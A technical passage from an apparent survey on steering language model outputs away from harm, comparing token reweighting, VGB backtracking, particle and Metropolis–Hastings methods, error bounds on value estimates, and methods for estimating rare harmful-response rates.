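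| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, token reweighting | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

All of these responses pass, so the error changes which acceptable responses the program writes but not how many are acceptable. In safety steering, a similar error could make answers gradually more evasive without making them safer.

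The errors add up because the estimates break the rule that a prefix's value is the average of the values one step later. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the rule holds exactly, the distance depends on the size of the relative error but not on the length. A developer can make the rule hold by training a second language model and defining the value through the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Values predicted directly by a network need not satisfy the rule. For such a network, Zhu and Lu's bound on token reweighting gives a guarantee only if the one-step consistency error is below 1 / (2 × length), or 0.001 for 500 tokens.

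### A correct value that arrives one step late

In the other example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target multiplies a response's probability by e (about 2.72) for every 1 it contains. Under the target, 73% of tokens are therefore 1s. The score of a prefix is the exact value of that prefix without its last token.

This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for both candidate tokens. Token reweighting therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same number and produces 1s half the time, as the unsteered model does. At 100 tokens, the distance from the target is about 0.98.

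A harm monitor would have the same problem if it reacted to each risky sentence only after the next one had begun. The warning would be correct, but the program would already have chosen the risky sentence, so it could use the warning only by undoing that choice.

### How VGB writes and deletes

VGB adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling problems in theoretical computer science. (*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is in turn a special case of a more general random walk with rewinding.) At each move, the program draws one of these options, with probabilities proportional to their weights:

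- Write a particular next token, with weight p(token | prefix) × score(prefix + token).
- Delete the last token, with weight score(prefix).

Each step can also be a block of tokens instead of a single token. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version in which the program stays in place half the time, which simplifies the proofs.

When the score arrives one step late, the program still writes 0s and 1s equally often. But it continues 59% of the time after writing a 1, while after writing a 0 it continues only 35% of the time and otherwise deletes the 0.

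The chemist story shows how deletion makes up for a wrong score. In this example, everything after the opening counts as one step. The openings keep their misleading scores from before, 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, but the final judge is exact.

| Text so far | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | write A 67%, write B 33% |
| Opening A | finish safely 37.5%, delete A 62.5% |
| Opening B | finish safely 66%, delete B 34% |
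| Finished story | delete the last step 100% |

The program starts with A too often, but the same inflated score also makes it delete A too often. To see that these errors cancel exactly, give each link between a text and its one-step extension the weight

base probability of the longer text × its score

From any text, the random walk follows each link with probability proportional to the link's weight. In the long run, the time it spends at each text is proportional to the total weight of that text's links. A finished story has only one link, whose weight includes the final score but no intermediate scores. Safe stories that open with A therefore have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30, and those that open with B have 0.49, so 38% of finished stories open with A, exactly as in the target.

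The scores for A and B affect only how much time the program spends on unfinished text. Here the draft is a finished story 26% of the time.

### What the guarantees require

Rohatgi and colleagues' stronger guarantee requires an exact final score and, for every unfinished prefix, a score within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The finished responses can then come as close to the target as the user likes, even if ε is large. For a response of n steps, the walk needs roughly

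n² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves, times a logarithmic factor. At the end of the walk the draft may be unfinished, so the program may have to repeat the walk about n times. A known modification, which makes the program stay longer at finished responses, avoids this extra factor of n.

The factor of n² remains even when the values are exact, because the weights for writing then add up to the weight for deleting, and the program is equally likely to go forward or back. Such a walk takes n² moves on average to first reach length n. For 500 tokens that is 250,000 moves, compared with 500 for token reweighting, which would be just as accurate.

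Longer steps reduce the number of moves. With 20 blocks of 25 tokens, the walk takes about 400 moves. However, the program can't list every possible block, so it has to sample candidates at each move. With 32 candidates per move, as in some of the experiments, it would generate 320,000 tokens, enough for 640 complete responses, unless it reused earlier candidates.

A value learned from data may be badly wrong for a few prefixes, so a second guarantee limits only the average errors. At every length, these two averages over the target's prefixes must be at most 1 + ε:

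average of score / value ≤ 1 + ε

average of value / score ≤ 1 + ε

This guarantee doesn't need an exact final score, but it is weaker. Except for responses that together make up a share δ of the target distribution, every response gets at least δ / (48 × n × (1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With n = 20 steps, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.27, that minimum is about 1/15,000 of the target probability. The number of moves in the proof grows with n⁵ and exceeds 100 billion for these figures. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to reduce it, so the result is more useful for showing what information a score must contain than for choosing how many moves to run.

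Standard training reduces the absolute error on text from the base model, but this does not ensure even these average conditions. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which exactly one response passes and the score is 0 throughout the first half of every response. If each response has 40 tokens with two options each, no score is off by more than one in a million, but finding the right first half still takes about a million attempts.

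They also show that a relative error that is small on average over the base model's text is not enough, because the target may consist of text the base model hardly ever writes. This is less of a problem when safe responses are common. If the base model is safe 79% of the time, no text is more than 1.27 times as likely under the target as under the base model, so the average error can grow by at most that factor.

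### Experiments with letters, parities, brackets and code

None of the experiments tests harm. Most of them compare VGB with token reweighting, using values learned from sampled continuations. To save time, the program stops at the first finished response instead of walking for a fixed number of moves, and this can bias the output. In the chemist story with the misleading score, it would open with A 53% of the time, which is closer to the target's 38% than token reweighting's 67%, but the score's errors no longer cancel exactly.

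The three-letter task used responses of 5 to 10 letters and value networks trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples. Both methods used the exact final score, so every response passed. VGB's output was closer to the target than the other method's, and the gap widened as responses got longer. With plenty of training data, the number of moves grew roughly with the square of the response length, as the theory predicts.

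Rohatgi and colleagues designed the parity task so that the warning comes late. A response has 8 to 10 groups of four or five binary tokens. The last token of each group is 0 if the earlier tokens in that group contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. A response passes only if all these last tokens are 0. Neural networks have difficulty learning whether a count is even or odd, but they easily learn to recognise a last token of 1 once it appears. Partly trained value networks therefore detected each mistake one token late.

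Without useful guidance, token reweighting gets each group right half the time, so with ten groups it passes once in 1,024 attempts. VGB found passing responses faster, and its advantage increased with the number of groups. It had this advantage only during the stage of training after the network had learned to recognise the last tokens but before it had learned the parities.

For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of 32 correctly matched brackets, mostly square ones. They then gave it an unusual first half made up of round brackets. These are the results for 3,000 completions, without a judge for the finished strings:

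| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 16 candidates for each block of 4 | 90.2% | 53 | 272 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was far more accurate than token reweighting and, unlike choosing the best candidates, preserved variety. Adding momentum, which makes the program tend to keep writing or keep deleting, cut the number of steps by four fifths. But with an exact judge, repeating token reweighting until a string passed would have taken only 17 / 0.58 ≈ 29 steps on average.

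A second bracket test did use an exact final judge, on 12 first halves that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how far the positions of the opening brackets departed from the target's. VGB had a smaller error than token reweighting in all 12 cases, averaging 0.25 against 0.39, but VGB with momentum was no better than token reweighting. VGB took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for redrawing whole strings from the base model. Backtracking therefore saved only about a third of the steps, even though correct strings were rare, and unlike redrawing, it left some bias in the output.

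The bracket task also shows why deleting tokens worked. For the one first half that was examined closely, token reweighting often made its first mistake at the fourth to eighth of 17 tokens. The average estimated value fell soon afterwards, which gave a warning well before the end. There would be no such warning for harm that stays undetectable until the last sentence.

In the Python task, a model with half a billion parameters had to write a valid test for a short function in 32 tokens. The error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token reweighting. Differences in the types of object in the tests and in the share of distinct tests were within the margin of error. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the value network used only the last token's activations instead of the average over all tokens so far. This could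 matter for harm probes, many of which also use only the latest activations.

Another experiment used a score that detects violations only once they appear in the text. The model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Token reweighting blocked each "e" as it came up and produced misspellings such as "hamburgars". VGB could go back and rephrase, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent than those from token reweighting over a wide range of settings.

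### When the warning comes at the very end

The hardest case of late harm is a blind score, which gives every unfinished prefix a 1 and leaves the final judge to detect all harm. It is possible to calculate whether this score meets the average-error condition. The target probability of a prefix is its base probability times its value, divided by the value of the prompt. When this is multiplied by score / value, the prefix's own value cancels:

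average of score / value under the target = average score under the base model / value of the prompt

(This assumes that every prefix has some chance of a safe ending. Prefixes with no chance never appear in the target, so leaving them out can only lower the average.) In the chemist story, a blind score therefore has an average ratio of at most 1 / 0.79 = 1.27. The reverse ratio is at most 1, so the condition holds with ε = 0.27.

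VGB can avoid harm in this story with a blind score. After a dangerous middle, every ending scores 0, so VGB has to delete the middle, and it sometimes deletes the opening too. If it stops at the first finished story, that story is always safe and opens with A 41% of the time. But VGB uses more computation than redrawing whole stories until one passes. Counting the opening, the middle and the ending as one step each, VGB takes about 11 moves, while redrawing takes 3.8 steps and samples exactly from the target.

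The blind score fails the condition badly in the ten-step example, where every step has a one-half chance of making harm unavoidable. A draft that is still good after the first step has a value of 1/512, so a score of 1 is 512 times too high. Lowering the score to 1/1,024 everywhere makes it too low instead. Just before the last step, a draft that is still good has a value of 1/2, which is 512 times the score.

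The example also shows how the cost depends on the delay. Suppose that the score is the exact value of the prefix as it stood some number of steps earlier, and that the final judge is exact. Token reweighting starts again whenever every continuation scores 0. The average number of steps or moves needed for one safe response is then:

| Delay of the score | Token reweighting with restarts | VGB |
|---|---|---|
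| None | 10 | 100 |
| 1 step | 1,023 | 190 |
| 3 steps | 2,041 | 828 |
| 5 steps | 3,041 | 3,158 |
| No warning before the final judge | 4,609 | 18,334 |

Going back helps most when the warning comes soon after the mistake. With a delay of one step and a response of 20 steps instead of ten, VGB would need 780 moves, while token reweighting would need more than a million steps. But with a longer delay, VGB spends most of its moves writing and deleting continuations of text that can no longer end safely, and starting again takes less computation. If the warning comes late and safe responses are also rare, both methods take a lot of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether particle methods can match VGB's guarantees.

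### Text that the user has already seen

A service cannot delete text that a user has already read, so a service using VGB would have to hide the draft until it is finished. Even with exact values, a walk over 20 blocks returns to an empty response 19 times on average before it finishes.

Other methods go back only a short way. *CARE* (2025) combines a guard model with a buffer of recent tokens, so a program can roll back and correct unsafe text without disrupting what the user sees. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) instead trains the model itself to delete a chosen number of its latest tokens after a safety violation. This avoids discarding a long response because of one bad passage near its end.

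Both methods depend on going back far enough to reach text that can still end safely. With a 50-token buffer, the program could remove the chemist's promise to dictate a recipe only if the warning came within 50 tokens of it. A longer buffer allows later warnings, but the user has to wait longer for each piece of text.

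## How accurate a value must be for steering to work

Every method so far works better with exact values than with estimates. Zhu and Lu worked out how much error a score can contain before steering becomes unreliable or extremely slow. Their paper is about reasoning and doesn't test harm, and its theorems describe the worst case. The examples with the chemist story apply these theorems to harm, which goes beyond what the paper shows.

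### Two measures of a score

Zhu and Lu divide a response into T steps, each of which can be a token or a whole sentence. They describe a score with two numbers, both set by the worst prefix. The first is L, which limits how far the score can move in one step:

1 / L ≤ score(prefix + step) / score(prefix) ≤ L

The second is the one-step consistency error, ε. It limits how far a score can depart from the average score one step later, when the base model writes that step:

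1 / (1 + ε) ≤ score(prefix) / (average score one step later) ≤ 1 + ε

Suppose a prefix scores 0.80 and has two equally likely next steps, which score 0.60 and 0.90. The drop from 0.80 to 0.60 means L is at least 1.33. The later scores average 0.75, so ε is at least 0.067. Exact values always have an ε of 0, but their L can be large.

### What one draft can guarantee

For token reweighting with a single draft, Zhu and Lu prove that

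total variation distance from the target ≤ 2 × T × ε

The scores at each step imply a distribution over prefixes of that length. The distributions for neighbouring steps agree if the scores are consistent, but otherwise they can differ by up to 2ε, and a single draft cannot correct for this. Later steps don't enlarge an existing difference, so the total difference is at most 2ε times the number of steps.

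For 100 steps and a distance of 0.1, ε must therefore be at most 0.0005. At ε = 0.005 the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The actual distance may be much smaller than the bound. In the three-letter example, where the score was 10% too high after every a, ε is at least 0.05, so the bound is already useless at ten letters. The actual distance there was 0.06.

### Why some targets take exponential time

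Zhu and Lu also prove that no sampler can do well on every problem if its only information about the target comes from such a score. In their proof, the good responses all share one beginning, which the sampler isn't told.

Suppose a response has 30 steps with two equally likely options at each. Every prefix scores 1 for the first 20 steps. After one secret 20-step beginning, each of the last ten steps doubles the score, and after any other beginning, each step halves it, so L is 2. The base model writes the secret beginning about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20), but responses with that beginning score so high that they make up just over half of the target distribution.

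To get within a distance of 1/3 of the target, a sampler must produce the secret beginning more than one time in six. The scores contain no information about that beginning during the first 20 steps, so the sampler has to try beginnings until it finds the right one, which takes at least 2^20 / 6, or about 175,000, attempts. In general, the time grows as L^(2T/3).

A small consistency error slows this growth because it limits how much the score can leave out. The bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2T/3) / 6. With ε = 0.01, the bound is less than one attempt for 100 steps, 127 for 1,000 steps and 73 million for 3,000. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential growth disappears. For example, at ε = 1/T, (1 + ε)^(2T/3) never exceeds 1.95.

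This result matters little for most safety steering, because it applies only when the base model almost never writes the target output. When 79% of responses are safe, redrawing whole responses until one is safe takes 1.27 attempts on average, however inaccurate the score for unfinished text is. The exponential growth in computation could become a real problem for prompts that the base model nearly always answers harmfully.

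### How many drafts are enough

Carrying several drafts and resampling them can reduce the distance further. If the base model writes the steps, Zhu and Lu prove that this number of particles is enough for a distance of d:

N = L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2 × d)

For T = 100, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and d = 0.1, this is

64 × 100 × 1.01^594 / 0.2 ≈ 11.8 million

They prove a separate bound for the twist-induced proposal, which chooses each step by base probability times score. This bound doesn't depend on L:

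| Consistency error | Distance guaranteed with one draft | Sufficient particles, base model as proposal | Sufficient particles, twist-induced proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,000 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | 43,000 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 58,000 | 365 |
| 0.01 | no guarantee | 11.8 million | 795,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and they don't predict how many particles a real system would need. The second row shows how loose they are. One draft already guarantees a distance of 0.1, yet the particle bound for the same proposal is 135, an oddity Zhu and Lu point out themselves. For the last row, their lower bound is less than one attempt, so the theory allows almost any answer up to 795,000. The formulas do show how the requirement grows. The total time grows exponentially in T if ε stays fixed, but only as T² if ε shrinks as 1/T, because the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) then stays bounded.

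A distance of 0.1 is also a weak goal when harm is rare. If 2% of the base model's responses are harmful, the base model is already 0.02 from the target without any steering. Requiring a distance of 0.001 instead would raise the number of particles from 11.8 million to 1.18 billion.

### Accepting or rejecting whole responses

Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that corrects a finished response instead of carrying many drafts. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to turn an inaccurate sampler into an accurate one:

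1. The program writes a complete response by token reweighting. At each step it draws several candidates from the base model, picks one with probability proportional to its score, and records the candidates' average score.
2. It divides the response's final score by the product, over all steps, of the chosen candidate's score divided by the recorded average. The result is the response's correction.
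3. It writes another response in the same way and replaces the current one with probability min(1, new correction / current correction).
4. It repeats the third step a set number of times and returns the current response.

The product in the second step measures how strongly the scores favoured this response while the program was writing it, so dividing by it removes that advantage. The program never needs the target's normalising constant. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which applies the same algorithm to text that must follow a grammar, explains that the constant cancels when the program compares two responses.

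In the chemist story, take the misleading score of 1.0 for opening A and 0.5 for B, with an exact judge, and count everything after the opening as one step. If the program can compute the averages exactly, every response it writes is safe, but 67% open with A. The corrections are

safe story with A: 1 / ((1.0 / 0.75) × (1 / 0.60)) = 0.45

safe story with B: 1 / ((0.5 / 0.75) × (1 / 0.98)) = 1.47

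The program always accepts a change from A to B, but accepts a change from B to A only 31% of the time. The share of stories with A falls from 67% to 51% after one round, 44% after two and 41% after three, approaching the target's 38%.

With exact averages, Zhu and Lu prove that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most

1 − 1 / (1 + ε)^(2T)

For 100 steps and ε = 0.01, this factor is 0.86, so 16 rounds are enough for a distance of 0.1, and 47 for 0.001. If the program has to estimate the averages from sampled candidates, the guarantee needs roughly T² candidates per step, or about 10,000 for 100 steps. With fewer candidates, the program converges more slowly but still to the same target, because the correction uses the estimates it recorded.

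The table compares the methods when ε is proportional to 1/T. The times ignore constant factors.

| Method | Time | Effect of asking for a smaller distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting, one draft | T steps | cannot go below the limit set by ε |
| Particles, base model as proposal | L^6 × T² / d | time grows as 1/d |
| Backtracking (VGB) | L × T³, times logarithms | time grows as log(1/d) |
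| Accept-or-reject correction | L × T³, times logarithms | time grows as log(1/d) |

According to Zhu and Lu, VGB also needs an estimate of L(1 + ε) in advance to set one of its parameters. VGB must make its moves one after another, whereas particles can advance in parallel. Golowich and colleagues therefore put the waiting time at about T rounds for particles and at least T² for VGB. The accept-or-reject method can also generate its responses in parallel, because none depends on the current response.

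*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that needs no score for unfinished text. The program cuts the current response at a random point, has the base model rewrite the rest, and accepts the new response with a probability that depends only on the difference between the scores of the two complete responses. Like best-of-N, it doesn't have to forecast late harm. However, if the cut comes after a dangerous passage in the middle, the rewrite will be harmful too, and the program can't remove the harm until a later attempt cuts before that passage.

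### A late warning and a real change in risk

A judge that gives harmful responses a score of 0 makes L infinite, because the score must fall from a positive number to 0 at some step. Zhu and Lu's particle bound is then uninformative, even if every value is exact. To get finite numbers for the chemist story, we can suppose the judge gives harmful stories 0.01 instead, and count the opening, middle and ending as three steps.

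With exact values, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.01 when a dangerous middle follows opening B, so L is 98. This drop is correct, because the middle gives new information about how the story will end.

The blind score is 1 for every unfinished story, so the fall from 1 to 0.01 comes at the last step and L is 100. This is almost the same L as for the exact values, even though the blind score does not indicate which unfinished stories are dangerous. The consistency error does distinguish the two scores. It is 0 for the exact values, because the harmless middles balance the dangerous ones, and 99 for the blind score, because every ending after a dangerous middle scores 0.01 while the middle itself scores 1.

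| | Exact values | Blind score |
|---|---|---|
| L | 98 | 100 |
| Consistency error | 0 | 99 |
| Token reweighting with one draft | exact | no guarantee |
| Sufficient particles, Zhu and Lu's bound | 13 trillion | 1.5 × 10^37 |
| Sufficient particles, average-case bound | 1,500 | 2,300 |

The last row uses a theorem by Golowich and colleagues, which replaces the worst prefix with averages:

distance ≤ √(C / N) × (T + sum of √D over the unfinished lengths)

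Here C is the largest factor by which the true value can rise in one step, and D is the average squared relative difference between the prefixes that the score favours and those that the true value favours. The theorem doesn't limit how far the true value can fall, so a sudden turn towards harm isn't a problem. It also gives the blind score a reasonable guarantee, because most of the base model's stories are safe. In the earlier ten-step example, where safe text is rare, the same formula gives 20,000 particles for exact values and 1.4 million for a blind score.

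Even these figures are far too high for the chemist story, where best-of-four with a strict judge came within 0.002 of its target. The average-case bound isn't always lower. For 100 steps, exact values and a C of 2, it requires 2 million particles, compared with 32,000 from Zhu and Lu. Golowich and colleagues proved a far lower minimum for exact values with the base model as proposal, on the order of √T particles.

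They checked their theory on a task where they could compute exact values. The base model and the target were the same language model with different prompts, so the value of a prefix was the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. Both the size of the steps and the accuracy of the score predicted how far the output was from the target. But their mathematics results showed that a smaller distance doesn't always mean more correct answers, and nobody has run the corresponding test for harm.

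A developer could estimate the consistency error by sampling next steps and comparing their average score with the current one. A blind score would pass this check at every step except the last, because a score that never changes always equals the average of the next scores. The check therefore has to include the judge's score for finished responses. It can also miss rare prefixes. If a dangerous prefix appears once in a million responses, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, so the measured error will be close to 0 even though the worst-case error is 99.

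### Whether training can reach this accuracy

The requirement that ε shrink as 1/T comes partly from measuring errors one step at a time. Zhu and Lu show that it disappears if every score is within a fixed factor, 1 + g, of the true value. The sufficient number of particles is then

N = L^6 × T × (1 + g)^6 / (2 × d)

If every score is within 10% of the true value, the earlier example with 100 steps needs 57,000 particles. Such a score may still have a consistency error of up to 21%, and for that error the earlier formula gives more than 10^53 particles. The smaller number doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the score in the secret-beginning example is far from the true value for the first two thirds of the response.

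Training on final labels fits this condition better than it fits a limit on one-step errors. The condition is still hard to meet for prefixes that nearly always lead to harm, because training does little to correct large relative errors there. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training can meet the conditions their guarantees require.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives one reason why steering might fail. It studies processes in which each later step blurs the effect of an earlier one, and shows that the number of final labels needed to judge a step can grow exponentially with its distance from the end. With fewer than roughly 1 / (η^k × Δ²) labels, no test does much better than guessing. Here k is the number of remaining steps, Δ is the size of the step's original effect, and η, which is below 1, describes how much information survives each step. With η = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5,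 the threshold is about 780 labels for a step 50 steps from the end and 150,000 for one 100 steps from the end.

Harm that appears late doesn't necessarily have this problem, because an early choice can largely decide it. The two openings of the chemist story lead to harm 40% and 2% of the time, however many harmless sentences come before the recipe. A few dozen labelled stories with each opening would usually be enough to detect this gap.

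## Estimating the frequency of rare harm in finished responses

A developer who steers a model also needs to know how often harm occurs, to decide whether steering is worth its side effects and later to measure how much harm is left. For one prompt, this frequency is one minus the prompt's value, so it is a forecast made before the first token. When 16% of responses are harmful, as in one test of value-filtered decoding, a few hundred responses give a good estimate. Much rarer harm also matters for large services. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that scale, a harm rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 harmful responses a day.

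### Why plain sampling fails

The plain method is to write N responses and count the harmful ones. If the true rate is p, the estimate has no bias and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. That variance is tiny when p is tiny, but the error is large compared with p itself:

typical error / p = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

If one in 100,000 responses is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 harmful responses on average. About 90% of such samples contain none, so the estimate is zero. Most of the others contain one, which makes the estimate ten times too high. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the true frequency takes about 100 harmful responses, which means sampling about ten million responses in all.

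The judge's mistakes also matter more when harm is this rare. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 will produce 100 false alarms for every harmful response.

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed by drawing them from a substitute model that produces harmful ones more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the harm rate of a single prompt. As in sequential Monte Carlo, weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the substitute corrects for the change of model. A good substitute is hard to find because the ideal one would produce only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

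### Keeping drafts at every score level

Weighted ensemble sampling takes all its text from the base model and changes only how many drafts it continues from each prefix. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The program starts N drafts, each with weight 1/N, and pauses every few tokens to do the following:

1. It sorts the drafts into groups, for example by the level of a harm score.
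2. It gives every group that contains a draft about the same number of places.
3. It fills a group's places by drawing from that group's drafts, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. It divides the group's total weight equally among the new copies.

At the end, the estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful responses.

Suppose that after the first few tokens, 990 of 1,000 drafts score low and 10 score high. One in 1,000 high-scoring drafts ends in harm, and no low-scoring draft does, so the overall rate is one in 100,000. Each group then gets 500 of the 1,000 places, which gives each high-scoring draft a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002. On average, the 500 high-scoring drafts produce 0.5 harmful responses, compared with 0.01 from 1,000 plain samples. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 0.00002, or one in 100,000, which matches the overall rate.

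The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, because copying within a group leaves each draft's expected weight unchanged, as resampling does in sequential Monte Carlo. The choice of groups affects only the variance. By Liu and colleagues' formula for large N, the groups in this example reduce the number of drafts needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 48. If the score were unrelated to harm, the same groups would nearly double the number needed, because half the drafts would go to 1% of the text.

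Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies promising drafts, but it allocates places in proportion to the weights. If the high-scoring prefixes had a twist 100,000 times that of the others, they would take 99.9% of the places. This is efficient if the twist is right, but if it is wrong, almost no drafts remain where the harm really starts, whereas the weighted ensemble would still have 500 there.

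### The comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story task, using the same 33-million-parameter story model. They used four story openings, continued each for 20 tokens, and paused after every fourth token. A story counted as harmful if a toxicity classifier's score passed a threshold set for that opening.

Every method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The weighted ensemble used all of them for drafts. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and LMTailRisk, the importance sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks*, used 10,240 for training and 4,096 for the estimate. The reference rates come from 1,048,576 plain samples per opening. The table gives the average estimate over 40 runs and the standard deviation between runs, in toxic stories per 100,000. For plain sampling, the standard deviation is calculated from the variance formula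 with the same budget.

| Opening | Reference | Spread of plain sampling | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Ensemble, classifier score only | Ensemble, activations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once upon a time" | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 ± 10.1 | 2.9 ± 6.3 | 0.3 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 2.5 |
| A strange cabinet | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 ± 4.3 | 1.7 ± 3.7 | 1.9 ± 4.8 | 1.3 ± 2.0 |
| A rhinoceros | 4.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 ± 7.4 | 4.5 ± 7.9 | 4.4 ± 6.8 | 4.2 ± 5.5 |
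| Ben and Tom | 9.1 | 8.0 | 15.4 ± 52.3 | 11.6 ± 41.8 | 5.2 ± 5.9 | 6.3 ± 9.9 |

The last column shows a version of the ensemble that groups prefixes by the base model's internal activations at the first two pauses and by the classifier's score at the last two. Its averages were off by 10%, 4%, 4% and 31%. When the ensemble grouped prefixes by the classifier's score alone, its errors were 88%, 50%, 1% and 42%. The errors were 47%, 11%, 8% and 70% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and 31%, 35%, 3% and 28% for LMTailRisk.

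These errors are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Each reference is based on only 13 to 95 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 10% to 28%. The methods' averages are also uncertain. For the first opening, twisted sequential Monte Carlo's average has an error of 1.0 but a standard error of 1.6.

The spread is more informative, and it is large for every method. Neither twisted sequential Monte Carlo nor LMTailRisk had a smaller spread than plain sampling would have had with the same budget. The activations-first ensemble's spread was clearly smaller for two openings, about the same for the third and larger for the fourth. All three methods avoided most of the zero estimates. For the first opening, plain sampling would return zero in 73% of runs, compared with 18% for the activations-first ensemble and 23% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Avoiding zeros doesn't necessarily reduce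 the spread, because many small positive estimates and a few very large ones can have the same spread as many zeros and a few large estimates.

The result for LMTailRisk contrasts with *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which reports matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimating rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tasks and models differ. Including training in the budget also puts any method that could reuse its training for a larger estimate at a disadvantage.

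Estimates can vary little between runs and still be wrong. With the classifier's score alone, the ensemble's estimates for the first opening varied so little that Liu and colleagues' formula gives a 24-fold gain over plain sampling, yet their average was only an eighth of the reference. Some toxic stories probably develop from low-scoring prefixes, whose drafts carry large weights. If none of the 40 runs produces such a story, both the average and the measured spread are too low.

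The method was also sensitive to its settings. For the first opening, Liu and colleagues tried 32 combinations of activation type and switching point. The errors ranged from 10% to 209%, and 22 combinations did worse than twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Raising the number of activation groups from 12 to 16 increased the error from 10% to 91%, which can happen because dividing the drafts equally leaves fewer in each group. Cutting the number of drafts by 16% increased the error to 96%, although in theory it should widen the spread of estimates by only 9%. These jumps suggest that a few large estimates largely determine the average of 40 runs. Without a reference rate, a developer would not know which setting to trust.

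Regardless of these averages, the activations-first ensemble has the advantage that a developer can apply a new definition of harm to old drafts and still get an unbiased estimate, because every draft comes from the base model. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for the rhinoceros story, the reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The ensemble's estimate from the old samples was off by 1%, compared with 61% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 58% for LMTailRisk. The last two had learned to generate stories that exceeded the old threshold, so their samples included few stories with milder toxicity.

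### Why late harm is difficult for these methods too

Most prefixes in this task are probably benign and score very low, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a learned twist starts training with almost no positive examples. At the first opening's rate, 10,240 stories from the base model have only a 20% chance of including a toxic one. Kim and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any target the base model rarely writes. The small training budget made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues had trained their twists on about 5 million short texts, nearly 500 times as many as the 10,240 stories here.

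The weighted ensemble needs no training, but its groups must still differ in future harm. When it groups prefixes by the classifier's score, it places the boundaries at the median, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th and so on. The lowest group therefore holds half of the prefixes but, with about a dozen groups, gets less than a tenth of the drafts. If harm comes late, it starts from low-scoring prefixes like these, and the method gives them fewer drafts than plain sampling would. The estimate is still unbiased, but most runs would underestimate the harm.

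Grouping prefixes by their activations relies less on the score, because the program only has to put prefixes with similar chances of leading to harm together, without identifying which group is dangerous. Rare kinds of prefix automatically get more drafts. But if the activations don't separate dangerous prefixes from safe ones, the groups don't help. As a check, Liu and colleagues also formed the groups at random, and between 73% and 95% of those runs returned an estimate of zero.

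The successful runs relied on a score that rose before the end. In one example, a story about a stubborn donkey scored −4.1 after eight tokens, 0.7 after twelve and 6.3 after sixteen, by which point the donkey wanted to put his head out of a hole. Two copies of the draft then passed the threshold of 7, one by adding that he wanted to "kick it". The score at eight tokens gave no warning, but the later rise left time to make copies. If a harmful recipe first appeared in the last sentence, the score would not rise early in this way. As in this example, these stories often count as toxic because of quirks in the classifier.

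### Multilevel splitting and complete samples

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(score ≥ final level) = P(score ≥ level 1) × P(score ≥ level 2, given level 1) × …

A one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The program draws a set of samples, sets the first level so that a fixed share of them score above it, and replaces the rest with copies of those that did. It then changes the copies at random while keeping them above the level, and repeats the process with higher levels. The estimate is the product of the shares that scored above each level.

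Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this method to estimate how often a given token is a model's most likely next token when the input is random. They change internal activations instead of text, because activations can be changed in small steps. This requires approximating the distribution of real activations, and errors in the approximation bias the estimate. Their models have one to four layers, and the event is a single token, so the results are not evidence about prefixes of long responses.

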